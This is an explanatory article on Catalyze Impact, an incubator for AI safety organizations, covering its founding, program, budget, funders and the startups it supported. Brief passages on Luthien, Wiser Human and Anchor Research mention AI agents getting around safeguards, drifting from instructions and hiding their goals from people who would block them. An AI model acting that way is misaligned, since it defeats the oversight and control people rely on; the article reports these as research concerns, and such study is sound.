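# Catalyze Impact: an incubator for AI safety organizations

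## How Catalyze Impact began and why it wants more AI safety organizations

Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit incubator for organizations that work on AI safety, which includes technical research, security and governance work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Alexandra Bos started it in 2023. Incubators help founders start organizations, often before they have a team or a settled plan, while funders usually judge proposals that are already worked out. Catalyze's first full program ran online and in London from November 2024 to February 2025 and took founders of both nonprofits and companies. Catalyze Impact says eleven organizations took part. A copy of its program page kept by the Longterm Wiki gave a total of about 15 by March 2026.

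Catalyze Impact (2025) says it helps founders decide on a direction and reach co-founders, expert mentors and funders. To match co-founders, it introduces potential founders to each other and has them work together to test whether they fit. Seed funding is the first money, in grants or investments, that lets a new organization begin work. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* puts a useful amount for an AI safety nonprofit at around $50,000 to $300,000.

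### From independent researchers to organizations

Bos first planned Catalyze Impact as an incubator for independent researchers, self-employed people who live on grants and choose their own research questions. In spring 2023 the organization advertised for a co-founder among followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that supplied many of the early people in AI safety. Bos was a recent graduate in governance, economics and development, living in Amsterdam. She had set up and led the team behind a TEDx event at Leiden University, and had reached the last selection round of Charity Entrepreneurship, a program that trains people to found charities and pairs them with co-founders. According to the advertisement, she had little technical background.

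It said Catalyze would help researchers raise money, connect them with peers and mentors, and coach them to keep to their plans. Catalyze would also offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing legal entity receives a researcher's grant and handles the administration. The researcher would then count as an employee, though Bos told one commenter that this should not constrain what the person studied.

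Bos based her case for all this on a shortage of jobs. She estimated that 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing AI safety research, and argued that graduates of training programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, mostly could not find positions. She feared that some would move into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. They could do independent research without an employer, but that required fundraising skill, self-management and a willingness to take career risks, which many capable researchers lack. A commenter objected that several groups already did parts of what she proposed. Bos agreed that the services were not new, but said most of the added value came from packaging them for people who had finished their training.

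By autumn, Catalyze Impact still held that too few research positions existed, but it no longer saw independent research as the solution. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, it described independent research as something that talented people "resort to" when they cannot find a post, and a poor option for anyone with a mortgage and a family. Catalyze would instead incubate research organizations, which could go on to employ others. Bos had by then found two colleagues: Kay Kozaronek, who had co-founded a small AI safety research group, and Gábor Szórád, who had 15 years of experience in running operations. When Catalyze announced the new program in November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field debates ideas, it named Charity Entrepreneurship's program as its model.

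Bos's guide *Deciding What Project/Org to Start* outlines the method she used "to settle on founding Catalyze", much of it borrowed from Charity Entrepreneurship. She gathered about 85 ideas and scored them in a weighted factor model, a table of ratings on several criteria, some of which count more than others. Four people who knew her and the field checked the top 30. She then spent four to six hours researching each of the best ten ideas and another 15 to 20 hours on each of the best three, roughly 100 hours in total for these two rounds. She left detailed impact estimates out of the scoring because she did not think she could make them accurate, and covered impact in written reports instead. Her assessment of impact, the most important consideration, therefore rested on her judgment, which is probably unavoidable in a field with so little evidence.

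The guide doesn't name the rejected ideas or explain why support for independent researchers was dropped. The Manifund proposal says Bos had spent "the past months" on such research and the team had compared dozens of options, so at least a large part of the exercise probably took place between the two plans. Another hint is that Bos asked the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many of the grants to independent researchers, whether a small group would have a better chance of funding than the same people applying individually.

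### The argument in five premises

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which a program's activities are supposed to lead to its goal. Catalyze's, as it stood in late 2023, comes down to five premises:

1. Many people with training in AI safety research cannot find a position in which to do it.
2. Existing organizations will not grow fast enough to employ them.
3. People who could found new organizations lack co-founders, skills and contacts.
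4. A program lasting a few months can supply these.
5. The organizations that come out of it will reduce the risk of severe harm from AI.

Catalyze gave no count of the people without positions. When a reader of the spring advertisement asked for the numbers on MATS graduates, Bos replied that MATS was still compiling them. The best-known estimate came that September from Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he guessed that suitable people outnumbered positions by a factor of 2 to 20. The low figure counts those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one counts those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He based the estimate on Apollo's own hiring round, which he thought had drawn enough good applicants to start a handful of new organizations, and on the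 people he had seen other groups turn away. He wrote that he had no solid methodology and that, as a new founder, he was biased. One reader reasonably asked why salaries in the field were so high if the pool was so large. Employers may have been competing for a few experienced people while turning away many beginners, but in that case the field lacked experience, which new organizations run by beginners supply slowly.

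Hobbhahn estimated whether existing organizations could grow fast enough, using arithmetic he called speculative. He compared the 100 to 500 people then working full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 on the Apollo program. The gap is roughly a factor of a thousand. If AI that transforms the economy arrives around 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033 or earlier and preferred tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years or so. His case for new organizations therefore depends mainly on the shorter forecast, although he also wanted the field to diversify whatever the date. Catalyze had a simpler reason. It had gathered that scaling up is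 hard and not always the best move for a given organization. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay had come to the same view after talking to people inside such groups, who described the difficulty of coordinating a larger staff and the way one project's reputation affects the others.

Of its premises, Catalyze had the most direct evidence for the claim that would-be founders lack help, because it had asked a number of them what stood in their way. It did not publish their answers. Snodin's *Incubating AI x-risk projects* similarly reports that Rethink Priorities, a research organization that tried to launch AI safety projects in 2023, received unsolicited requests for help from several promising founders.

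Snodin led that effort, and his account is also the main evidence against the idea that a program can supply what founders lack. Between April and December 2023, his team put about two and a half years of full-time work into incubation. It began with around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, and looked for founders for four. It expected to launch one outside project in January 2024, in addition to one it ran itself. The team then moved away from incubation. Money was scarcer than it had expected, and funders were skeptical of incubators in particular. Suitable founders were hard to find because the projects required knowledge of the field, contacts in it, and a strong motive to avoid doing harm. Many of the ideas did not need a new organization because an existing one could have taken them on. Snodin also came to doubt the weighted factor model, which Bos had also used, and thought it would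 have been better to learn the views of the field's central people.

Snodin's team picked the projects first and then looked for people to run them. Catalyze planned to bring together a cohort of founders, some with their own research ideas, and let them test one another. Snodin listed cohort programs among the promising approaches his team had not tried. Charity Entrepreneurship, the organization best placed to try one, had already declined. In the forum thread *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI*, a representative wrote that the organization had turned down money for such a program many times and that no one on its staff ranked AI as the top cause. The representative also named four other groups that had tried or meant to try, and added that incubators in this area had not yet produced much.

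Catalyze defended the last premise, that the new organizations will reduce risk, by arguing that they would allow large, well-funded collaborations and a wider range of approaches to alignment. Hobbhahn added that most of the people whom new organizations would employ could not contribute at all without them, so little is lost even if more than half of those organizations fail. But one commenter on Bos's spring plan doubted the value of more homemade theories of alignment. Another commenter, responding to Hobbhahn's essay, argued that each independent organization adds a point of failure, for example through leaks of dangerous information or accidental capabilities research, and that new teams should be part of established organizations.

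### Founders or money

In September 2025 Catalyze wrote that funding was available but that the field was held back by a shortage of talented founders to build the organizations it needed. Two years earlier, this claim would have been hard to defend. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, who worked mainly on grants for technical AI safety research. She replied to Hobbhahn that the foundation wanted to spend more but set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or career change. In the same discussion, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that even with twice the donations, the fund would prioritize independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organizations. These replies were discouraging if Bos had switched to organizations hoping that funders would prefer them.

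*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), by Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS and an adviser to Catalyze since 2023, supported the newer diagnosis. Kidd reported that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year from prospective fellows and 2.2-fold from prospective mentors, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. He blamed a shortage of founders and training programs, and argued that founders were scarce partly because the skeptical, cautious people who worry most about AI seldom enjoy starting companies. His growth figures show a backlog of applicants, but not whether founders, money or experienced managers would reduce it.

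EA Funds partly agreed with Catalyze in 2026, when it closed the Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. It argued that a great deal of philanthropic money was coming and that the field lacked organizations able to use it. It said good founders are hard to find, but it did not treat their number as fixed. Most people, it argued, weigh a new venture against a safe job and months of uncertain fundraising, and a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, yet many large funders do not make grants that small. EA Funds was seeking donations to make such grants, so it stood to benefit from this argument. If EA Funds is right, the shortage of founders is partly a shortage of early money, and Catalyze's network of seed donors fits that explanation better than its slogan about founders does.

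### The objections on LessWrong

The November 2023 announcement drew only a handful of comments, but they addressed the weakest part of its argument. One commenter, whom Catalyze's reply calls Joe, liked the program but thought its reasoning was too quick. Joe had no doubt that a great world would contain many more AI safety organizations, but answered "maybe" both to whether starting many new ones makes the world better and to whether helping them start does.

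The doubt is about which organizations get founded. Organizations differ enormously in their impact, and some do harm. It is easiest to found one in a subject that already has jobs, recognized skills and willing funders, but those subjects least need another organization. If an incubator makes every kind of founding a little easier, the same subjects will still be the easiest, and founders will keep choosing them. Joe wanted Catalyze to put disproportionate effort into people whose ideas are hard to explain. He also wanted it to tell funders that exploration needs at least two years of funding, because a team that may close in six months will not take a risky direction. Joe also questioned Hobbhahn's advice that a new group can spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, asking when the group would have time to understand the problem afresh.

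Catalyze's plans at the time leaned against Joe's suggestions. In its Manifund proposal, Catalyze said it would judge research directions by whether they had a clear path to impact, whether they could scale, and what an expert panel thought of them. Unfamiliar ideas tend to lack a clear path to impact at first. Catalyze did promise a panel with diverse opinions, which might save an unusual project if one enthusiast's support were enough. The program would last three months and end with presentations to funders. In the thread, Catalyze thanked Joe, called some of his points valid and said it would take them into consideration. It did not say how it would find neglected work or whether it would press funders for longer grants.

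Another commenter wrote that all the leading AI laboratories seemed to have come from attempts to found AI safety organizations, and asked whether Catalyze had a plan to prevent this. A third disputed the history, saying that Anthropic set out from the beginning to build large models and that DeepMind was never an attempt at a safety organization, although people concerned with safety supported both, as they did OpenAI, and safety was among the motives. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* sides more with the first account, saying that people in AI alignment keep creating AI companies and leading investment in them. Even if the third commenter is right, the concern still applies to an incubator, because if founders who cared about safety knowingly built frontier laboratories, then caring about safety is a poor guide to what a founder will build.

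Yet the first safeguard in Catalyze's answer was to select participants for their focus on impact and for shared values. The second was to help founders choose a legal form, write a charter that made a change of purpose harder, and vet investors and board members. A reader suggested also keeping an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, which would reduce the incentive to grow beyond that value. Catalyze had asked for ideas, but the thread has no reply to this one.

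According to the Manifund proposal, Catalyze was unlikely to incubate an organization that would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. That seems reasonable if the concern is a new rival to the big laboratories, since Hobbhahn estimated in 2023 that a group with less than about $50 million could not train models near the frontier. He saw a more ordinary risk in safety research that also helps developers build stronger systems, for instance when a team builds AI agents to test what they can do, or learns something new about how models work inside. A charter does little to prevent this, because the team may be following it. Hobbhahn suggested that each organization estimate the balance between safety and capabilities in its own output, consult trusted outsiders, and hold back some results. Catalyze's reply on LessWrong includes no such steps, and its published criteria for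 choosing research directions did not mention the trade-off.

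## How the program works, how it has changed and who pays for it

Catalyze Impact proposed a three-month program for up to 20 people who would set up technical research organizations. It relied on selection to keep out founders who might do harm, and in 2023 it wanted outside help choosing among their ideas. Researchers and engineers would bring ideas for an expert panel to judge. Catalyze would introduce them to entrepreneurial generalists who had at least about two years of project management experience and, ideally, had started a successful company. Everyone would spend the first month online in lectures, workshops and joint assignments, and the next two months in London, where they would settle into teams and start building their organizations.

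Catalyze expected researchers to be harder to find than generalists. It rated the likelihood of attracting fewer than seven suitable technical participants with a promising proposal as medium, and the likelihood of attracting fewer than seven entrepreneurs as low.

Catalyze Impact planned to start the program in the first quarter of 2024, but postponed it to the second quarter, then to about August, and finally to November. Meanwhile, it tested parts of the idea on a small scale. It ran a one-week product design sprint with a new organization that evaluates AI models. It also advised other founders, introduced them to possible partners and funders, and hosted a dinner for about 25 people interested in AI safety entrepreneurship. By mid-2024, about 130 people had expressed interest in the program.

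| | 2023 proposal | Pilot, 2024–25 | Offer in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One month online, two in London | Online in November and December, in London from January | Individual support without fixed dates |
| Way in | Application, with an outside panel judging research ideas | Application by a September deadline | Contact form |
| Size | Up to 20 participants | Over 200 applicants, 11 organizations | No cohort size given |
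| Field | Technical research | Technical research in the call, wider in practice | AI safety, security and resilience |
| Living costs | About $2,400 a month, plus accommodation | Stipend on request | Stipend |

The pilot was broader than its call for applications suggested. Catalyze Impact opened it to founders worldwide, and the organizations included a company making secure enclosures for AI hardware and a nonprofit that protects AI company whistleblowers. Neither is a research organization in the 2023 proposal's sense.

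### One applicant's way through the pilot

Catalyze Impact accepted applications until 8 September 2024 and described three kinds of founder it wanted. Technical founders needed research or engineering experience and a good understanding of AI safety. Generalists needed to know finance, law or hiring, or to have founded an organization before, but only needed about as much knowledge of AI safety as an introductory course gives. All-rounders had some of both profiles. Applicants needed either a preliminary plan of their own or a willingness to work on someone else's. Catalyze also looked for persistence, a wish to prevent severe harm from AI, and readiness to change course when new information came in.

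The call did not mention the expert panel, and it is unclear whether outsiders judged any of the pilot's research ideas. When Catalyze Impact advertised for staff in 2025, it described interviews and final admission decisions as work for its own team. The panel had been its main safeguard against backing weak research proposals, so dropping it would have made admissions depend much more on the judgment of a few people.

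In November the engineer would have started working online with other participants on short projects that both tested the partnerships and developed the proposal for the organization. Towards the end of this phase, the engineer and a chosen partner had to say whether they wanted to commit to the next phase together, and Catalyze assessed whether the pair was a good fit for it.

On a strict reading of the call, anyone without a partner would have had to stop there. Yet at least seven of the eleven organizations that Catalyze Impact later introduced listed a single founder. Either Catalyze let people continue alone or some pairs separated during the program. In both cases, matching cofounders was a smaller part of the pilot than the call implied.

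The in-person phase began in January 2025 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several AI safety groups. There the engineer would have worked on the organization itself, prepared to raise money and kept testing the partnership. Catalyze provided office hours with mentors and advisers, introductions to people in the field, and a stipend for those who asked for one. Francesca Gomez, who co-founded Wiser Human, one of the eleven organizations, recalled weekly sessions with the team and its mentors and praised their candid feedback. The 2024 call didn't include a lecture series like the one in the 2023 proposal, although several graduates said they had learned how to build an organization.

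In early February, Catalyze scheduled a round of nonprofit proposals for its donors and a pitch event for its investors. It promised no particular support after that. An earlier plan had included a third phase of individual coaching and help with fundraising. Similar support may have continued informally, since Gomez wrote after the program that she was still benefiting from the team's expertise.

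### The budget and the possible cuts

In its Manifund proposal, Catalyze Impact put the cost of one cohort at $635,000, or about $32,000 for each of 20 participants. The three largest items were accommodation in London ($149,000), stipends ($146,000) and eight months of salaries for a team of four ($139,000, or about $52,000 a year each). The proposal also budgeted $41,000 for office and venue rent, $24,000 for participants' travel, $20,000 for the team's own travel and administration, $18,000 for lunches and $15,000 for guest lecturers. Catalyze then added a buffer of 15%, or $83,000. Slightly more than half of the total would have gone on housing, feeding, transporting and paying the participants.

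Catalyze said it would try to run a reduced program if it raised at least $260,000, and it was frank about what each saving would do to the quality:

- **Fewer participants.** Taking 16 people instead of 20 would save about $67,000 at the proposal's prices. Each person would have fewer possible partners, so a smaller share would find one. Catalyze thought this could greatly reduce the number of successful organizations.
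- **No accommodation.** This would save $149,000, but Catalyze had budgeted more than $3,700 a month for each participant's housing and only $2,400 for the stipend. Some of the people it wanted could not have afforded to come.
- **Two months instead of three.** A month less would save about $49,000 in stipends, and more if the lost month was one in London. Founders would have little time to prepare their first fundraising round, which might put off senior people with families and mortgages.
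- **More of the program online.** If nobody came to London at all, Catalyze would save around $232,000. It would then be harder to judge whether co-founders suited each other, and participants would build much weaker networks.

Even a fully online program for 20 people would have cost about $370,000 with the buffer, so the $260,000 version must have combined several of these cuts.

By mid-2024 Catalyze reported that it had raised about $130,000 and could run "an adjusted version" of the program. This was half of its stated minimum and less than the proposal had budgeted for salaries alone. The pilot reflected some of the savings. The call described about a month in London instead of two, and participants had to request a stipend. Catalyze may also have raised more money between the summer and November.

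Catalyze has not published the pilot's final cost. Its last report on Manifund, from 2025, accounts only for the roughly $16,000 it raised there, most of which it spent on salaries and on staying in operation until the pilot was funded. Without the full figure, outsiders cannot calculate a cost per participant or per organization to compare with the $32,000 in the proposal.

### Who has funded Catalyze

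Catalyze's first known grant was $30,000 from Lightspeed Grants, a program financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main donors to AI safety. Catalyze dated the grant to August 2023, and Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the same amount among that year's grants.

Most of the Manifund money came from Ryan Kidd around the end of 2023. Kidd was already an unpaid adviser to Catalyze. He was also a regrantor, someone who receives a budget from a funding platform and decides which grants to make with it. Bos had told him that $5,000 would keep Catalyze going for one more month. He chose to give $15,000, enough for three months, so that Catalyze would not fail while waiting for larger donors.

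The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a more recent grant of $74,000 for Catalyze's general support, again from Tallinn. It is the largest grant that a funder's own records confirm. Of the $74,000, $40,000 was a Speculation Grant, an advance that the fund awards before its evaluators finish their work, and the other $34,000 was new money. Ashgro, another charity, receives the grant on Catalyze's behalf.

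Twelve evaluators in three tracks recommended about $34 million in total in that round. Catalyze's entire grant came from the three evaluators in the freedom track. The six in the main track and the three in the fairness track recommended nothing for it, so its support within the fund was narrow. Survival and Flourishing Fund explained in 2023 that its process favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that everyone finds acceptable, which makes the narrow support less damning.

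Catalyze may also have received about $122,500 from the Long-Term Future Fund, but this grant is unconfirmed. Catalyze wrote in 2023 that it was applying to the fund, and a grant of that size would explain most of the $130,000 it had raised by the following summer. In its updates on Manifund, it did not name the donors behind that sum. Catalyze had also been applying to Open Philanthropy and planned to approach wealthy individuals and the British government's AI task force, but it did not list any of them as donors in its updates.

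The three confirmed sources add up to about $120,000, of which $104,000 came from Tallinn. The unconfirmed grant would bring the total to about $240,000 over more than two years, well under half of what Catalyze had wanted for a single cohort. Private donors may have given more money on top of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations throughout the fall, but no award to Catalyze is known.

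### The Seed Funding Circle and the Investor Network

Apart from stipends, the money for new organizations comes from outside donors and investors, and Catalyze runs a network for each. Its Seed Funding Circle is for individuals and organizations able to donate at least $15,000 a year to nonprofits. Its Investor Network is for venture capitalists and angel investors (wealthy people who put their own money into young companies) with at least $20,000 a year to invest. Catalyze uses these figures to measure capacity. Members do not have to contribute to any round, and there is no minimum if they do.

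In each round, donors in the Circle see three to six proposals, mostly from organizations that Catalyze has incubated. Catalyze expected to hold two rounds a year and estimated that each would take a member two to ten hours. Donors can choose what to fund or defer to independent regrantors who know AI safety well. Deferring lets donors take part if they care about the field but cannot judge the proposals themselves. It also leaves the decision to people outside Catalyze, which has an interest in seeing its own founders funded. Investors attend pitch events for companies that have typically not received investment before.

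Catalyze had in mind $50,000 to $300,000 for each nonprofit, but a donor who only just met the minimum for joining the Circle could cover less than a third of the smallest such grant. Giving six nonprofits $50,000 each would take the full yearly capacity of 20 such donors, or a few much richer ones. Catalyze did not say how many members the Circle had when it invited new ones ahead of the February 2025 round. Members don't have to give, so a founder who finished the program had a good introduction to funders but no guarantee of money.

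### Plans for 2026 and what became of them

In September 2025 Catalyze Impact announced a large expansion. It planned to run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. It also planned to open an office in the United States by the end of 2025 and expected to sponsor visas there from 2026. It advertised two full-time posts, one running the programs and the other finding and selecting founders, with salaries of roughly $75,000 to $150,000. The new hires would ideally start in early November and preferably work in the San Francisco Bay Area.

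Catalyze's team was still very small, and the new people would be its second or third hires. The Happenstance profile *Alexandra Bos* describes Bos as co-founder and chief executive, still in Amsterdam. *Mick Zijdel*, on the same site, describes a program and operations manager in London who works on recruitment, program design, logistics and support for participants. Both profiles date from around November 2025. It is not clear whether Kozaronek and Szórád, who had joined Bos by 2023, were still involved, or whether Catalyze filled the two posts and opened the American office. The 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would not quite have paid one new employee for a year at the bottom of the advertised salary range, so the expansion depended on money that does not appear in public records.

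By March 2026 Catalyze was describing a different service, with no application deadline, start date or cohort. According to a copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, Catalyze promises founders "highly customized" one-to-one help with direction, partners, mentors and funding, and a stipend so that they can work full-time on the new organization. Founders can also join private sessions with experienced people such as Eric Ho, who runs Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Those interested fill in a contact form.

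One-to-one introductions offer a founder fewer potential partners, and less chance to compare them, than the program Catalyze proposed in 2023. Catalyze then considered a choice of partners so essential that it argued against even a small reduction in the number of participants, and it wanted them to test one another by working together. But someone with a partner and a plan no longer has to wait for a program to begin, and many of the pilot's organizations had only one founder anyway. Help with choosing a direction has also become more prominent. In 2023 Catalyze expected researchers to arrive with their own proposals, but it now keeps a list of opportunities for founding organizations, to which Bos has added other people's suggestions.

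It is unclear whether Catalyze ran a cohort in 2026, and there is no public sign of one. In June, the newest post listed under Bos's name on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Catalyze had advertised the pilot and introduced its organizations, was still the September hiring notice. Based on the total on its website in March, Catalyze had probably helped about four organizations since the pilot, but it did not say when it supported them or whether they went through a program together.

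Catalyze has also held public online conversations with founders, which cost little and may bring in new candidates. At least 165 people attended its *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI*, about the research institute that tracks trends in AI, and 159 attended its *Q&A with Jacob Lagerros*, whose company works on securing the data centers that train and run advanced models. Neither event page gives a year.

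## The organizations it incubated

In March 2025, about a month after the pilot's fundraising events, Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations that had taken part. It said members of its funding network had already given some of them their first funding, but it didn't say which ones. At least four of the nonprofits wanted more than $300,000, the maximum Catalyze had in mind for a seed grant. Two of the eleven soon merged to form Coordinal Research. By the summer of 2026, Coordinal was dormant, and the founder of Luthien had left the product he built.

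### Luthien

Jai Dhyani, a former machine learning engineer at Meta and a graduate of MATS, founded Luthien in Seattle to work on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm from AI systems that may act against their users' wishes. Most of the research took place in laboratories. Dhyani wanted to try it in everyday use, starting with minor problems such as misbehaving coding assistants. He hoped the lessons would help companies that might one day have to control far more dangerous systems. By March 2025 he had a proof of concept. It is unclear how much of it existed before the pilot, or what Catalyze contributed beyond the general program.

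Soon after the pilot, Luthien reported that it had raised about $187,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $150,000 of this as a one-time seed grant, and the rest came from individuals, including Ryan Kidd, the Catalyze adviser who had also funded Catalyze. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later added an advance of $30,000. Dhyani's transaction record on Manifund lists about $170,000 in donations to Luthien, including a payment of $125,000 in late 2025. Unless that payment includes money already counted, Luthien raised well over the roughly $200,000 that Dhyani gives as its total. He accounts for about $164,000 of spending, 87% of it on pay.

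Luthien used the money to build Luthien Proxy, free software that sits between an AI model and the programs that use it, and can monitor or change what passes between them. In early 2026, Dhyani and Scott Wofford also set up a company, Luthien PBC, to see whether the work could continue as a business. Investors paid all of the company's costs. UW CoMotion's *Luthien*, a University of Washington listing, also names Wofford as a co-founder of the nonprofit. Catalyze did not mention him in its introduction, so he probably joined after the pilot.

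The software worked, but Dhyani left the project in about June 2026. In *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, Dhyani explains that its design had become outdated. Luthien Proxy was supposed to serve many different applications at once, but this mattered less after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became so popular. Claude Code also came with safeguards against many of the same everyday faults, and AI companies were monitoring their models more thoroughly. Most of Luthien's daily work went into compatibility problems, which taught Dhyani little that a frontier laboratory could use. Finally, Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions through outside software, so Luthien could no longer assure users that their accounts were safe.

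Dhyani considers this one of the best ways to fail, because the leading developers now have practical experience with such safeguards. That may well be good for safety, but it also suggests that the safeguards would have appeared without Luthien, and Dhyani had come to doubt that he could add much. He had also grown more skeptical of AI control in general. He argues that if AI systems expect people to block any goals of their own, they have a reason to hide those goals.

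Luthien PBC still maintains the software under Wofford. Dhyani kept the nonprofit and used it to start Separatrix, a research project on making cooperation with people the better strategy for AI systems. Separatrix started with about $30,000 left over from Luthien, according to its *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*. By late 2026 the project had received another $205,000 through Manifund.

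### Coordinal Research

Two participants in the pilot, Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau, who was still keeping his company secret, planned to use AI agents to automate AI safety research. Mehta asked for $100,000 to work quickly for six months. Thibodeau wanted $400,000 and expected AIs to make up more than 99% of his workforce. The two had already begun working together when Catalyze introduced their organizations separately. Shortly afterwards, Coordinal Research described itself as the former Lyra Research, in the process of merging with Vectis AI, and said its team had formed during the program.

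Catalyze's contribution is easier to trace here than in the other cases. Mehta had recently finished MATS and left an engineering job. He settled on automated research while building a weighted factor model for his Catalyze application. During the program he worked with another participant until they parted ways in late January 2025, then joined Thibodeau. A funder who heard both men pitch at Catalyze turned them down, but backed them that spring after someone at a shared office reintroduced Mehta.

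Mehta's Manifund record shows six donations to Coordinal Research totaling $125,062, the largest being $85,000. The founders had trouble settling on a legal form. Coordinal told one funder too late that it was becoming a nonprofit and had to wait for the next round to reapply. By mid-2025 it had become a company instead, and the donations had turned into an investment that would later convert into shares. If the company were sold, Manifund would return the proceeds to the donors' accounts on its platform.

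Mehta and Thibodeau built prototypes, ran workshops on AI coding tools for MATS, and joined a startup accelerator in September 2025. There, Mehta concluded that investors in AI safety mostly wanted security products, and that getting strong funding would mean giving up much of his original aim. The founders parted in October. Mehta found a new partner in November, but they split in late January 2026.

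He then made a last attempt alone, spending about $30,000 on computing to improve his system's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Dhyani had helped to create. In a month its average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches the reference solution. Newer AI models soon equaled or beat that score. A friend who tried Coordinal's app in February could not work out how to use it. In April, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) rejected a $1 million budget because it wanted more research experience. Coordinal has been dormant since, although Mehta has kept the code and may return to it.

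A system that can automate safety research can also automate capabilities research. Coordinal planned to publish its findings but give only vetted safety researchers access to the underlying tools. This precaution was more specific than the charters Catalyze had proposed in 2023, though it depended on the company's judgment and security.

Mehta came to believe that a grant that is too small may do more harm than good, because it keeps a founder trying without paying for the work. After computing and contractor costs, $125,000 could not have covered two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. EA Funds, by contrast, considers small first grants decisive for many pilot projects. Both views may be right. A small grant can pay for a test of an idea, but Coordinal was trying to build a full research platform.

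### TamperSec

Jonathan Happel's company makes a secure box that fits around existing AI servers. The box should detect changes as small as a few nanometers and erase a secret key when someone tampers with the hardware. This could make it harder to steal an AI model. It could also help governments enforce an international agreement on AI, since they can trust a monitoring device in another country's data center only if nobody can secretly alter it.

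TamperSec was one of the more mature organizations in the pilot. Happel had about ten years of experience in product development and had worked on the company full-time since September 2024. By March 2025, TamperSec had built two versions of the hardware. Catalyze listed itself among the company's supporters but did not specify what it had provided. Other supporters included Impact Academy and a program run by the startup incubator Entrepreneur First.

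The largest known sum came from a specialized funding round in the second half of 2024. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $461,000 to TamperSec, of which $376,000 was to come from Jaan Tallinn and $85,000 from Blake Borgeson. Catalyze's own funding events began in February 2025, so they did not lead to this grant.

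After the pilot, TamperSec advertised three jobs, with stock options and help with British visas. It sought up to $1.5 million to expand its engineering team and speed up development, and another $500,000 for a way to share the results of outside security tests without revealing how the attacks worked. Happel hoped to bring a product to market in 2025, but it is unclear whether he did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026), a design for checking the data that enters and leaves an AI data center, cites the company's website as an example of tamper-proof enclosures.

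### Netholabs

Netholabs records the brain activity of mice as they move freely. Catalin Mitelut, Christian Larsen and Jamie Boyd founded it to work towards whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how a brain works. It uses wireless recorders and automated enclosures to track many brain regions over long periods. The team wants to test whether neural networks trained on the recordings can reproduce what the brain does.

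Netholabs's stated aim is to preserve and enhance human agency. Supporters of emulation connect it to AI safety by arguing that a digital mind copied from a human would begin with recognizably human motives, unlike an AI system trained in some other way. Emulation might also allow people to keep up with advanced AI. A common objection is that studying the brain in such detail could help developers build more powerful AI long before anyone can emulate a person. The time required is also a problem if transformative AI arrives soon, since Netholabs was still collecting data from mice.

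The company was already well established by the end of the pilot. In March 2025 it had working equipment and planned to open a third animal research facility, near a university in the London region. It planned to release its first datasets within a year and to expand its enclosures tenfold. It was registered in Delaware with a British subsidiary and was looking for investors, but didn't specify an amount. It also invited grants for individual projects, such as a seminar on what brain emulation means for AI safety.

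### Wiser Human

Francesca Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek, who had experience in risk management, software engineering and AI safety research, founded Wiser Human in London. They study how AI agents could cause severe harm and which safeguards would still work if an agent tried to get around them. Gomez says Catalyze gave them mentoring and candid feedback.

In March 2025 they planned to spend the next year developing a repeatable way to assess these risks and testing existing safeguards. They also wanted to demonstrate failures to senior people responsible for risk, who might otherwise trust measures that did not work. They sought $400,000 for this work. They expected to be a nonprofit but had not ruled out becoming a company.

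Wiser Human and Luthien both drew on AI control research, but Luthien offered users a tool, while Wiser Human wanted to give decision-makers evidence. This may leave Wiser Human less exposed to competition from AI companies, because outside testing becomes more useful as those companies build more safeguards for themselves.

### The other five pilot organizations

Two of the others worked with employees of AI companies. More Light, which Jay Ready founded in London and San Francisco, protects insiders who want to hold their employers to account. It said in March 2025 that it was already protecting someone in a dispute with a major AI developer and supporting witnesses, and that these people had faced intimidation, surveillance and cyberattacks. Understandably, it named neither the people nor the company, so its account can't be checked. More Light wanted about $700,000 for its first year,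 including an emergency fund for insiders. AI Leadership Collective took a more cooperative approach, with fellowships to help employees of leading laboratories start safety projects where they worked.

Diogo Cruz started Anchor Research to study AI agents that run for days or weeks. An agent might pass a short safety test and still drift from its instructions later. Cruz had built a first version of a testing framework and wanted $50,000 to $200,000 to hire researchers and run longer experiments. His request was one of the smallest in the group, and his research question was clearly defined.

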